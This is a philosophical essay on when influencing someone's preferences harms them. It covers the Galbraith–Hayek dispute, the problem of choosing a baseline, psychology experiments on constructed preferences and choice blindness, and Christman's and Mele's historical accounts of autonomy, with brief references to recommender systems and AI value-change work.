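# When influence over preferences is harmful

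## What it means to influence a preference, and why a baseline is needed

The ethics of preference change is the study of when it is acceptable to change what another person wants, and when doing so harms that person. Moral philosophers, welfare economists and psychologists have worked on it. AI researchers have joined them more recently, because software that learns what its users like may also change what they like.

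Parents, friends, schools, advertisers and neighbours shape everyone's preferences, mostly without anybody minding. So influence alone does not show that anything went wrong. The natural test is to compare what a person wants now with what she would have wanted on her own, but nobody can say what that would have been.

### Basic and derived preferences

A preference is a disposition to rank one option above another, such as tea over coffee, a quiet life over a famous one, or honesty over profit. Tastes, aims and values all count. Preferences help cause choices, but a choice can change while the preference stays the same. Someone who switches to the bus because the train fare doubled may still prefer the train at equal prices. In *Preference Change*, a short philosophical introduction, Strohmaier and Messerli (2024) treat preferences as mental states that cause choices, whereas many economists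 have used the word as shorthand for the choices themselves. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) use a looser definition that includes any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a liking or disliking.

Some preferences rest on beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine someone choosing between two lottery tickets, one on the left and one on the right. She is indifferent until she learns that the left ticket is the winner, and then she prefers it. That preference is derived, because it comes from her wish to win and her belief about how to win. A preference she holds for its own sake is basic (Strohmaier and Messerli say "fundamental").

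The line is less clear than the lottery example suggests, because information can also change a basic preference. In another of their examples, a sociable person reads a letter with news of a death and loses her taste for company. The news changed what she likes without teaching her anything about whether parties are a good means to some other end.

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that basic preferences don't change and are the same in everybody. On their account, a heroin addict has the same desire for euphoria as everyone else, but his past use has made it harder to produce, so he takes more. If that were right for every case, the subject would reduce to questions about what people know and how hard it is to get what they want. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that being able to build such a model is not a reason to believe it, which seems correct.

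The distinction between derived and basic preferences matters because a change in a derived preference leaves in place the standard by which a person judges whether she is better off. If a swindler persuades someone that the right-hand of two tickets is the winner, he changes her preference between the tickets but not her wish to win, and we can judge what she lost by that wish. When a basic preference changes, the standard changes too. Suppose someone who prized wealth comes to prize poverty and gives her money away. She is worse off by her old preferences and better off by her new ones, and it isn't obvious which we should use to judge the change.

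### Influence and harm as comparisons

To influence a preference is to make it differ from what it would have been under some stated alternative. Suppose a woman's liking for jazz, on a ten-point scale, would be 8 after a month with one music app, 7 after a month with a rival app, and 2 after a month without music. The first app raises her liking by one point compared with the rival app and by six compared with no music, so we can't say how much it influences her without specifying the alternative, or baseline.

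This definition measures difference from a baseline and ignores how the preference actually came about. If a father took his son to concerts, but an aunt would have taken the boy to the same ones if he hadn't, then the father made no difference compared with the aunt, even though he was the one who took him.

Harm has the same shape, with one more blank to fill. Let *a* be the influence that occurred and *b* the alternative. Write P(*a*) and P(*b*) for the preferences the person ends up with in each case, and V(*a*) and V(*b*) for how well she fares by some standard V. Then:

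- *a* influenced her, relative to *b*, if P(*a*) ≠ P(*b*);
- *a* harmed her, relative to *b*, if V(*a*) < V(*b*), and it harmed her through her preferences if the change in them accounts for the gap.

Choosing *b* does not determine V. If V is the satisfaction of her preferences, we still have to choose whether to measure it by P(*a*) or P(*b*). Philosophers of economics know this as a general problem about welfare, and it underlies *Preference change and interpersonal comparisons of welfare* (Voorhoeve 2006). Anyone who thinks that satisfying preferences makes a life go better also assumes some standard for which preferences count. Some philosophers define harm without any comparison, as putting a person into a bad condition. That definition removes the need for *b*, but we still have to choose V.

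Influence can also wrong a person without harming them. A doctor who lies to a patient to make him love exercise may do him good and still wrong him. Several tests that philosophers propose for influence assess whether it was legitimate, and an influence can fail them even if it left the person no worse off.

### Galbraith and Hayek on wants that production creates

The problem surfaced in a dispute among economists over whether a rich society still needs to produce more. John Kenneth Galbraith thought that the need had become much less urgent. The principle of diminishing marginal utility seemed to support him, since the more bread a person has, the less another loaf matters to him. In *The Affluent Society* (1958, revised edition 1998), Galbraith described how his colleagues avoided this conclusion by refusing to compare one person's satisfactions at different times. In his account, they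 held that a man who was once glad of a decent diet and a dry roof, and who now buys cable television and eccentric loafers, has become a different man, and "there is no real standard for comparison". Chirat (2020) points out in *A reappraisal of Galbraith's challenge to Consumer Sovereignty* that Galbraith was being ironic. Galbraith believed that one could rank wants by urgency, but he admitted that he could not prove his colleagues wrong.

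In *The Dependence Effect* (1958), Galbraith argued that a person's wants can be urgent only if they are "original with himself". They cannot be urgent if someone must create them for him, least of all if the process of production that satisfies them also creates them. He imagined a man whom demons assail each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the demons simply arrived, there would be every reason to find him the goods he craved. But if he had first cultivated the demons, and each purchase stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

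Galbraith argued that production creates wants through emulation, as one man's purchase becomes his neighbour's wish, and through advertising. His later edition put American firms' advertising spending at about $110 billion in 1987, though he noted that not all of it went to creating wants. He concluded that if a demand would not exist without contrivance, its utility apart from the contrivance is zero.

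Galbraith allowed that wants with bizarre or even immoral origins can deserve satisfaction, and objected only when satisfying wants is what creates them. In an invented example, a household has ten wants and satisfies eight of them. After a decade of growth and advertising, it has fifteen wants and satisfies thirteen. Two wants go unmet in both years, so a count of unmet wants shows no progress, and the household resembles Galbraith's squirrel, keeping up with a wheel that it turns itself. A count of satisfied wants shows a gain of five, even though both counts start from the same facts about who influenced whom.

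The free-market economist Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (*Southern Economic Journal*, April 1961). He fully accepted Galbraith's premise that innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn to desire everything else because they see others enjoying it. But he denied that this shows anything about how important a want is. Nobody would feel a need for literature if nobody had produced any. Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him, and schools set out to instil such tastes, sometimes with the help of the people who write the books. If a want were worthless because the thing that satisfies it also created it, literature would be worthless, along with nearly everything else in human culture.

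David Henderson's Econlib encyclopedia entry, *John Kenneth Galbraith*, calls this the most fundamental criticism of Galbraith's argument. It is decisive against the sentence about wants being "original with himself." Galbraith gets his zero by taking a world without the contrivance as the baseline and counting only the wants that would exist there. By that method, a love of novels also scores zero. Chirat defends Galbraith by arguing that he, too, thought all wants were social products and cared about how urgent they were. That is a fair account of the book as a whole, though Galbraith's wording invited the criticism.

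In his second argument, Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want, but he thought no producer can. He argued that firms promote their own goods without coordinating, that the example of other consumers outweighs any one firm's pressure, and that every buyer still chooses among all the offers. Henderson's entry supports Hayek with the case of General Motors, which Galbraith had treated as a firm that could decree the shape of the American car. Its share of the American market fell from about 50 percent to less than half that by 2005. This is good evidence that one carmaker could not dictate which car people wanted, but it doesn't settle whether carmakers together taught people to want cars.

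Hayek showed, then, that learning a want from others does not discredit it, but he did not say what would. His concession implies that deliberate determination of wants by one party would be a reason for concern, though he never explained why, or how much determination it takes. Galbraith later made the weaker claim, which Chirat quotes, that the management of consumers need not be complete so long as it bends their behaviour broadly to what producers need. Hayek's reply barely addresses such partial influence. Deliberate determination cannot be enough to make influence harmful, since a teacher who succeeds completely in giving a pupil a taste for poetry has deliberately determined a want, and Hayek offered the teaching of literature as an example of influence at its most innocent. His reassurance also depends on competition between influences. Where one party controls most of what a person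 sees and hears, that reassurance no longer holds, and we still need to know what would discredit a want.

### The baseline argument

A general argument lies underneath the exchange.

1. A changed preference harms a person only if she is worse off for the change than she would be under some alternative.
2. A verdict of harm therefore needs a baseline: a set of preferences, or a course that her preferences would have taken, to put beside the ones she has now.
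3. One candidate is the set of preferences she would have with no influence at all. There is no such set.
4. Another candidate is the preferences that she would have acquired from the influences that would otherwise have occurred. Those have no special standing.
5. A third is the preferences she had beforehand. Earlier influences produced them.
6. So no candidate has authority merely because of where it comes from, and whoever picks one owes a further reason.
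7. That reason has to come from a standard of value: a view about which preferences, which ways of acquiring them, or which lives are better.

Step 3 takes Hayek's point to its conclusion. Without language, parents and the example of others, a person would have only the preferences that come from hunger, cold and perhaps sex. A child who grew up with no influence would be badly neglected, not a truer version of the adult, and any preferences she had would show the effects of the neglect.

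The alternative in step 4 is at least real, or can be reasonably guessed at, and it is the one to estimate for many practical purposes. But suppose a tobacco company gets a young man to start smoking, and a rival would have done so a week later. Measured against what would otherwise have happened, the first company had almost no effect on him. By the same measure, the rival would have had almost no effect either, even though he now smokes. Courts that award damages also ask what would have happened without the wrongful act, but they can do this because the law has already settled which act was wrongful. When the act is an influence on someone's preferences, whether it was wrongful is still in dispute.

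An example for step 5 is a girl whose family has taught her that women should not read, but who learns to read at school and comes to love it. Judged by her earlier preferences, the school harmed her. Using those preferences as the baseline favors whichever influence reached her first. It also wrongly treats leaving her preferences unchanged as neutral. Nora Ammann, who writes on AI alignment, includes this point in the central claim of her 2023 essay series, *The Value Change Problem*, which is that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor block legitimate ones.

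Another possible baseline is the person's authentic preferences, meaning those that count as her own by some standard. Such preferences may well exist, but nobody can find them by removing every influence on her, so anyone who appeals to them must first argue for the standard.

The argument supports the conclusion that calling an influence on preferences harmful requires a standard of value, which no neutral fact about a person's original wants can replace. It does not follow that influence on preferences is never harmful, because the argument shows only that being influenced is not enough to prove harm. Similarly, surveyors must choose a zero point before they can state an altitude, but a summit is higher than the valley below it whichever zero they choose.

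In some cases, every plausible baseline gives the same answer. For example, a man's friends might talk him into a drug habit that leaves him ill, broke and wishing he had never started. He is worse off by the preferences he had before, by those he would probably have formed otherwise, and by most of those he has now. Judging him worse off still requires a standard, but nearly everybody agrees on it.

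The strong conclusion also proves too much. If the lack of a neutral baseline rules out harm, it rules out benefit as well. Learning to love novels would then do nobody any good, and Hayek's defence of literature would fail along with Galbraith's attack on advertising. To avoid this, a defender needs an extra premise. She could say that no standard of value is better than any other, but then a broken leg would not be a harm either. Or she could say, more carefully, that a person's own preferences are the only standard, so that a broken leg harms someone while a new basic preference cannot. This is a serious position, but it relies on a standard of value, which the defender needs according to the weak conclusion. That standard also leads more readily to two conflicting judgments of a changed preference, one based on the old preferences and one on the new, than to a judgment that there was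 no harm.

Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and outright preference manipulation. This fits the weak conclusion, because showing that a preference changed leaves open whether the change was permissible or manipulative. They reject the defence that personalised recommendations and "nudges" (small changes in how a choice is laid out) affect only behaviour, because behaviour feeds back into preference. They say much less about where the borders between the categories lie, and they end by calling for legal and ethical frameworks to draw them. Some changes also seem to be neither permissible nor manipulative. Franklin and colleagues describe preference change as an externality, a side effect of changing behaviour, and an unintended side effect could be objectionable without anyone having manipulated anyone.

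### Three people who come to love jazz

In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) argues that human values do change. Next in the series, she claims that some of these changes are legitimate and others are not, and gives three short cases that challenge any proposed test.

Daniel does not care for jazz. He went to a concert with a friend who loves it, and was so bored that he slept through parts of it. But he suspects the music has something he cannot yet hear, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. At first he struggles to pay attention. Gradually the music begins to sound different to him, and in the end he loves it as his friend does.

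Elsa doesn't appreciate jazz either. She joins a cult that venerates the love of jazz as a core part of its ideology. The cult uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs for coercive persuasion of its members, and Elsa comes to love jazz.

Finley starts with no particular attitude to jazz. A recommender system, software that selects and ranks items for each user, shows Finley many videos about the joys of jazz, and Finley watches them. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed with jazz, goes to concerts and reads books about it.

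Daniel, Elsa and Finley all end up with the same harmless preference, a love of jazz, so the cases can't differ in whether that preference is good or bad for people. Ammann expects most readers to find Daniel's change largely unproblematic and Elsa's largely objectionable, and she judges Finley's to have something of both. She traces the difference to how far each person steered the process and could have stopped or redirected it, but she offers this only as a starting point.

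The baselines alone do not reproduce these verdicts. None of the three loved jazz beforehand. If harm were measured by distance from earlier preferences, Daniel, who went from boredom to love, would have a stronger complaint than Finley, who began with no opinion. Comparing the outcomes with what would otherwise have happened does not reproduce the verdicts either. Daniel would probably have stayed bored without his weeks of listening, Elsa would probably have stayed indifferent without the cult, and Finley might have watched a month of videos about something else and become obsessed with that instead.

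The cases have limits as evidence. They include no information about whether the new love harmed anyone, such as whether Elsa lost her savings or her friends, or whether Finley still gets enough sleep. Elsa's story also combines drugs, psychological pressure and a group with an ideology to spread, so a reader can be certain that something went wrong without knowing which of these was responsible. Finley's story combines passive exposure with a company's commercial interest in keeping people watching, so two readers who disagree about Finley may be reacting to different parts of the story.

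## How people come to have the preferences they have

To say that an influence changed what someone prefers, we need a way to find out what she prefers. Psychologists and economists have studied how to do this in laboratories since at least the early 1970s and have often found that the answer depends on how they ask.

Such a finding can mean two things. She may have had no answer ready and put one together from whatever the question brought to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. Or something may have changed what she values, so that she keeps the new preference long afterward. Suppose an app predicts that Finley, the viewer whom a recommender system led to jazz, will give a concert video four and a half stars, and Finley gives it four and a half instead of four. By the next morning, Finley may be back to rating it four. But if Finley deletes the app and is still going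 to jazz concerts a year later, what Finley values has changed. An experimenter can tell the two apart only by asking again later, without the original prompt and preferably in a different way. Most of the famous experiments do only part of this.

### Choosing, pricing and describing

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they considered each bet separately and stated the least they would accept for a ticket to play it.

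If both answers came from a single ranking, anyone who chose the safe bet would also ask more for it. Of 173 students, 127 (73%) asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The reverse mistake was rare, which counts against carelessness, since careless errors should go both ways. Students also reported equally strong preferences on the pairs where they reversed and the pairs where they didn't, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

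These students only imagined playing. In a later experiment, 14 students played for real winnings on a roulette wheel, after long individual instructions. Six of them reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so some of the time. Reversals were less common when people named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would sell it for. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, later reported an extended replication in Las Vegas.

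Their explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the odds. One student said his valuation of the long shot changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

In one interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, a student chose a 35/36 chance of 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600 points three times. He also priced both bets three times, asking 400 points for the safe one each time and 500, 650 and 550 for the long shot. The experimenter reminded people of their earlier answers before the last round, which makes the repetition slightly weaker evidence of steady preferences. Still, he consistently ranked the safe bet higher when choosing and the long shot higher when pricing. At his final prices, someone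 could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, buy that back for 400, and start again with 150 of his points. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for money and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six gave way after a little persuasion, three gave way after hearing how such a cycle would cost them, and two refused to change anything.

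Preferences also shift with the wording of a question. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on how AI systems shape preferences, cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky for the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die. If 90 patients in 100 survive, 10 die, so both descriptions give the same fact. Nudges often work by changing the wording in this way.

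Both effects involve preferences that people build on the spot. Nobody in the gambling experiments came to value money or safety differently because they had set a price. The patient who hears about deaths presumably wants to live just as much as the one who hears about survivors.

### Arbitrary numbers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec make the bolder claim that an irrelevant number can set what people will pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student said whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. The fifth of students with the highest numbers would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with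 the lowest.

But the students ranked the products in much the same order whatever their number. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues suggest that a buyer begins with a rough range, such as $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. She will refuse a price above the range and accept one below it. Inside the range, an irrelevant number can influence her first answer. She then keeps her later answers consistent with the first, so her choices look orderly even though their starting point was arbitrary.

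The students may not have known what the products were worth and may have taken the number as a hint, so Ariely and colleagues next tested something people could judge for themselves. They played 132 people an unpleasant high-pitched sound for 30 seconds, then asked some whether they would listen to it again if paid 10 cents and others whether they would if paid 50 cents. When everyone then named a price for listening to further sounds, the 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for about 60, and the gap did not close over nine rounds of pricing.

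In a version with larger payments, 90 students used the first three digits of their social security numbers as the starting price. Those with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average, and those with low numbers for $3.55. Afterwards they ranked the sound against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, and the number made no detectable difference to the ranking. The number had changed how much they charged for the sound but, judging by the ranking, not how much they disliked it. Their price was constructed, though it lasted for the half-hour or so that such sessions took.

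Other researchers have had trouble replicating the result. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, asked students for the lowest price at which they would sell each of six common products. Among the 79 students analysed, the correlations between the random number and the price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, and only one was statistically significant. In the 2003 study they ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. A second experiment, which asked for buying prices as Ariely and colleagues had done, found correlations close to zero, and another with lotteries found no effect. Fudenberg and colleagues used a laboratory instead of a classroom, a computer-generated number and some different products. They concede that these changes might explain the different results, but if so, the original effect is fragile.

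Two reviews of the wider literature also find that random numbers have weaker effects. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 results on how numbers affect judgements of many kinds. It reports a large average effect that weakens or vanishes when the number is random or when people have money at stake. Maniadis, in *Anchoring in economics*, pools 53 studies of buying and selling prices and finds a moderate effect, which is smaller than early studies reported and stronger when the number is not random. He finds no clear difference from financial incentives, which conflicts with the first review.

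Experience may matter too. Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2017), in *It's education, not gender*, found that a starting number had more effect on the wage people demanded for a task if they had less education and less work experience. This fits the idea that people who have often sold their labour have a narrower range of acceptable wages. But the study compared different people, and those with more schooling may differ in other ways.

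A number that is not random may carry information. If a shop prices one wine at $40 and another at $8, a customer can reasonably infer that the first is better, so her preference for it is derived. Recommender systems display such numbers too. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) showed people a system's supposed prediction of how they would rate television programmes or jokes, and found that people's own ratings moved towards the prediction. The raters could judge the programme or joke itself, so they had less need of a hint about its quality than the wine buyer. But they may have taken the prediction as a guide to what counts as a four on a scale of five. The ratings are evidence that people's reports changed, but we can't tell from them alone whether people would watch more of the same programme the next week. Field experiments on real feeds can test that better.

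### Choices that people did not make

A line of research that borrows its method from card magic offers better evidence that a change in preference can outlast the question that prompted it. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) showed 40 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a hidden card to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only about a third of the switches, even counting suspicions they voiced at the end. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they had not made. This failure to notice is called "choice blindness".

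Choice blindness also occurs with tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) let shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly swapped the samples and asked them to try their choice again. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. But a shopper can miss a swap without changing their taste. Someone who chose cinnamon-apple and then praises the grapefruit may be trying to give a helpful answer, and may still buy cinnamon-apple next time.

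Johansson and colleagues tested for this by showing the same pairs of faces again, this time without switching any. People repeated their original choice 93% of the time for ordinary pairs, but only 57% of the time for pairs where the experimenter had earlier switched the faces. When they had missed the switch, the figure was 44%, so they picked the face they had first rejected more than half the time. People with weak preferences may be more likely to miss a switch, which could have lowered the 44% figure. The 57% doesn't have this problem because it includes every switched pair, noticed or not. At the end, people rated each face. Faces they had rejected but then received after a switch scored 5.2 out of 10, against 4.6 for other rejected faces.

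The switch matters because of M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen's criticism of older studies, in which people rated some pictures, chose between two of them, and rated them again. The chosen picture's rating usually rose, which psychologists took as proof that choosing changes liking. Chen and Risen had another group rate the pictures twice and choose only afterwards. The same gap appeared, although a choice that came last could not have caused it. They proposed that people have stable preferences that ratings measure imperfectly. Someone who slightly prefers picture A may happen to give A and B the same score the first time. Her second rating and her choice will then both tend to favour A, even though she likes it no more than before. In the card experiment, a trick changes what people believe they chose, so their real choices cannot explain the difference in the same way.

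Another possible explanation is that people merely try to be consistent with what they think they chose. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* gives some evidence against this. In one of its experiments, people made a blind choice between two faces they liked equally, so chance decided which one they got. They rated that face higher afterwards, even though they already knew the choice had been random and had no reason to defend it.

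Liking a stranger's face is a minor preference, and these changes were measurable within a single session. Strandberg (2020), in *The malleability of political attitudes*, applied the method to politics by altering people's survey answers and letting them believe the altered answers were their own. He reports that this can lead to lasting changes in attitude, and that the changes are much larger when people also give arguments for the altered answer. Of these experiments, his come closest to showing a change in what people value, though someone could change their opinion on one political issue without changing their deeper commitments.

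### How far down the shaping goes

People still arrive at an experiment with some preferences. The random numbers could not have caused nearly all the students to rank the keyboard above the trackball, or caused people to ask higher prices for longer noises. Kanwal and Tran conclude from the research on choice that choosing changes preferences mainly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. That fits both the blind choice between equally liked faces and the idea of a price range with imprecise limits.

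Kanwal and Tran also separate preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity commitments to abstract values such as security and benevolence. They describe the values as relatively persistent. Much of the support they cite concerns whole societies, and a society's values could hold steady while many of its members changed theirs. They also cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, whose view is more telling. He argued that the conditions of early life form people's core values, and that a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. This replacement would matter much less if adults changed their values easily. Adults do change somewhat, and Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people give more weight to emotional meaning and close relationships as they age.

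Influence shapes stable values too. On Inglehart's account, prosperity or hardship in childhood shapes them, earlier and more slowly than the influences psychologists test in short experiments. Researchers cannot randomly assign children to different upbringings, so they have less experimental evidence about these deeper influences.

An investigator who wants to know whether an influence changed someone's preferences has to ask about them in the same way at baseline and afterward. If a casino had asked the student in the transcript to choose between the bets in March and to price them in April, it would have seemed to convert him to long shots. The baseline questions can also change later answers, as a first price or a supposed choice does. A comparison group that answers the same questions without undergoing the influence corrects for much of this, because the questions affect both groups.

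No study design can recover an exact earlier preference if the person only had a range. If a shopper would have paid anything from $5 to $30 for a bottle of wine, an advertisement that brings her to $25 has not overridden a prior valuation of $12. It may still have cost her money, which could be a reason to object to it. A firm preference gives investigators a more definite baseline, but firmness doesn't make it more authentic. For example, a girl whose family taught her that women should not read may have held that view very firmly before she went to school.

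## Judging a preference by how the person acquired it

Hayek showed that learning a want from others does not in itself discredit it. Several philosophers use a historical test to identify which ways of learning a want would. On this test, a preference is a person's own if she acquired it in the right way, even if other people influenced it. For example, Hyun's *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* (1999) defines authentic values partly as those whose causal history is free of coercion and manipulation.

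Philosophers usually discuss this test as a question of autonomy. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move a person are independent and authentic, from freedom, which concerns whether she can act on them. The test judges whether a change in preferences was legitimate, not whether it did harm, so a change that ruined someone can still pass.

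### Christman's three conditions

The philosopher John Christman worked out a detailed version. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, begins by admitting that "no person is self-made" and asks when values that others helped to form still deserve the weight that moral and political theories give them. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his answer in full. In outline, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

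1. she did not resist its development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance did not arise (or would not have arisen) under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection;
3. her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

A pupil may come to love Jane Austen because her teacher meant her to. She probably never thought about what the teacher was doing, but it is enough that she wouldn't have objected if she had noticed. The second condition excludes cases in which she fails to object because something, such as a drug, keeps her from thinking about it. The third is easy to meet. In his notes, Christman asks only that her beliefs contain no manifest contradictions and that her preferences be transitive, so that if she ranks tea above coffee and coffee above milk, she also ranks tea above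 milk. He refuses to require objectively good reasons for the desire, because that would disconnect autonomy from the decisions real people make.

The conditions don't limit what the desire is for, so a spiteful or servile desire can meet them. They also don't outright ban any method of forming a desire. Christman argues that for any process said to destroy autonomy, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. A mild case is the smoker in Garnett's *Freedom and Indoctrination* (2015) who hires a hypnotist to help her quit.

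### Ann and Beth

A story in Alfred Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents* shows why someone might judge a preference by its history. Ann is a philosopher who loves her work above almost everything else and puts in very long days. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she values many other things more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so without telling either of them, he hires brainwashers to replace Beth's competing values with Ann's. Beth now works as Ann does, enjoys it as much, and, like Ann, approves of her values when she reflects on them.

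Most people want to say that Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own and that Beth's is not. A test based only on present psychology cannot distinguish them, because in the story they are alike in everything it might measure, whether that is the strength of a desire, its fit with other desires, or the person's satisfaction with it on reflection. By such a test, either both women are autonomous or neither is, and Ann is about as good a candidate for autonomy as anyone.

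In practice, a close look at a person's present mind might expose brainwashing. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) discusses a related case of Mele's, in which psychologists give a killer's values to a gentle woman named Sally while she sleeps. They leave her memory intact, so she wakes up surprised by her desire to kill a neighbour. Ann would have no such surprise about philosophy. But Sally's surprise matters only as a clue to what happened during the night, which is part of her history.

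Some philosophers accept that history makes no difference. In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) attributes to Harry Frankfurt the view that even a person whose mind others have invasively manipulated is responsible for her actions, provided she has the right attitudes towards the desires that move her. Talbert himself argues that if manipulators turned a woman into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson and she then maliciously hurt someone, her victim could reasonably resent her, because she acted from real ill will. He may be right, but the victim could blame her for the injury and still think that the manipulators had wronged the woman by changing what she wanted.

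According to Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, David Shoemaker offers another reply. He holds that people cannot critically reflect on implanted values, so Beth's present mind would differ from Ann's after all. Weimer answers that a brainwasher can leave the victim's capacity for reflection intact and make the new values central to her identity. She will then judge everything else by those values and seldom judge the values themselves, which is how most people treat their deepest values.

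Christman's 1991 conditions distinguish between the two women. Beth would have resisted what the dean's team was doing if she had understood it, but nothing in the story suggests that Ann would have resisted the gradual growth of her love for philosophy.

### Mele's objection and Christman's second version

Mele agreed that history matters but denied that Christman's conditions were enough. In an example that Weimer retells, an addiction specialist named Alice decides, after careful reflection, to become addicted to heroin to experience certain phenomena directly. The craving develops as she intended. Later she realises the experiment is more dangerous than she thought and judges it best to get rid of the craving, but she can't. Under Christman's 1991 conditions, the desire was hers when it formed and stays hers for as long as it lasts. Mele thinks Alice clearly no longer governs herself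 with respect to it.

Mele also noticed that Christman required rationality only of the person's reflection on the past. He reports that Christman, in correspondence, wanted to require the person to be minimally rational in the present too. This helps with someone who has since lost her reason, but not with Alice, because she is thinking clearly.

Mele's own account, in the 1995 book, disqualifies a value if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life and, as a result, she is practically unable to shed it. Either condition alone would disqualify too much. De Marco and Cyr discuss Mele's example of Carl, who has sworn off snacks. A manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him one extra, resistible urge a day, and he gives in about 5% of the time. The urges bypass his judgement, but they are no harder to resist than the ones he has anyway.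 For the second condition, Weimer gives the example of Martin Luther, who said that he could do no other, but whose convictions still seem to have been his own. Together, the two conditions disqualify Beth's new values, provided she can't shed them. They don't disqualify Alice's craving, as Weimer points out, because she brought it on by using her judgement.

Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, replied to Mele by keeping the historical approach and extending it from desires to values, habits and character traits. He also admitted two problems. First, whether someone "would have" resisted the process that formed a preference can depend on accidents, such as the mood she would have been in when she noticed it. Second, a man might love being able to play the piano but hate how his teacher taught him. If he fought every lesson as a boy, he resisted the process, so the 1991 conditions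 do not count his adult love of the piano as his own.

By 2009 Christman had shifted his focus from the process to the result. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) quotes a version of his test in which we imagine the person reflecting on a value under a variety of conditions, in light of an adequate account of how she got it. She is autonomous if she would not then be alienated from the value, meaning that she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life. She must also be competent to reflect and to act on the value, and nothing may distort the reflection. The pianist passes this test because he can resent his teacher and still welcome the music, while Alice's craving rightly fails it.

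Beth is a problem for this version. Weimer argues that her response to the imagined reflection would come from her present psychology, which the brainwashers built, so she might hear the whole story and thank the dean. In a footnote to *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman himself raised this objection to a similar test by Robert Young, arguing that strong enough conditioning could make a person identify with a desire even after she learned its source. Christman could answer that Beth's implanted values distort her reflection. But she reasons exactly as Ann does, so the only reason to call her reflection distorted is how she acquired her values. The reflection was supposed to test whether that history disqualifies them.

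Quante also finds a difficulty in the word "alienated". If it covers any lack of wholehearted approval, hardly anybody with mixed feelings will count as autonomous. He thinks Christman must mean only vehement rejection, but that makes the test too weak. Christman himself raises a practical worry in *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, which is that tests of this kind seem to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

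### Steering the change and being able to stop it

Ammann assesses the change while it is happening. Her criterion is how far the person directs the process and how far they can still slow, stop or redirect it. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions. She still wants to test the criterion on hard cases such as parenting.

Ammann's criterion has an advantage over Christman's conditions because an outsider can partly check it, for instance by finding out whether members of a group can leave. But a person can meet one part of the criterion without meeting the other. Alice directed her change and then couldn't stop it, while someone who follows a feed wherever it leads may be able to stop at any moment without having directed anything. Ammann gives no rule for weighing the two parts against each other.

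Being able to stop isn't always desirable, either. A person might sensibly book a month at a remote retreat with no transport home, because she knows she would otherwise give up in the first week. Ammann recognizes the appeal of such cases. She also accepts that her criterion would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people had a way to back out. She thinks giving up legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes. That risk is a reason to adopt the criterion as a policy, especially for powerful influencers, but it doesn't show that every change that fails the criterion is objectionable.

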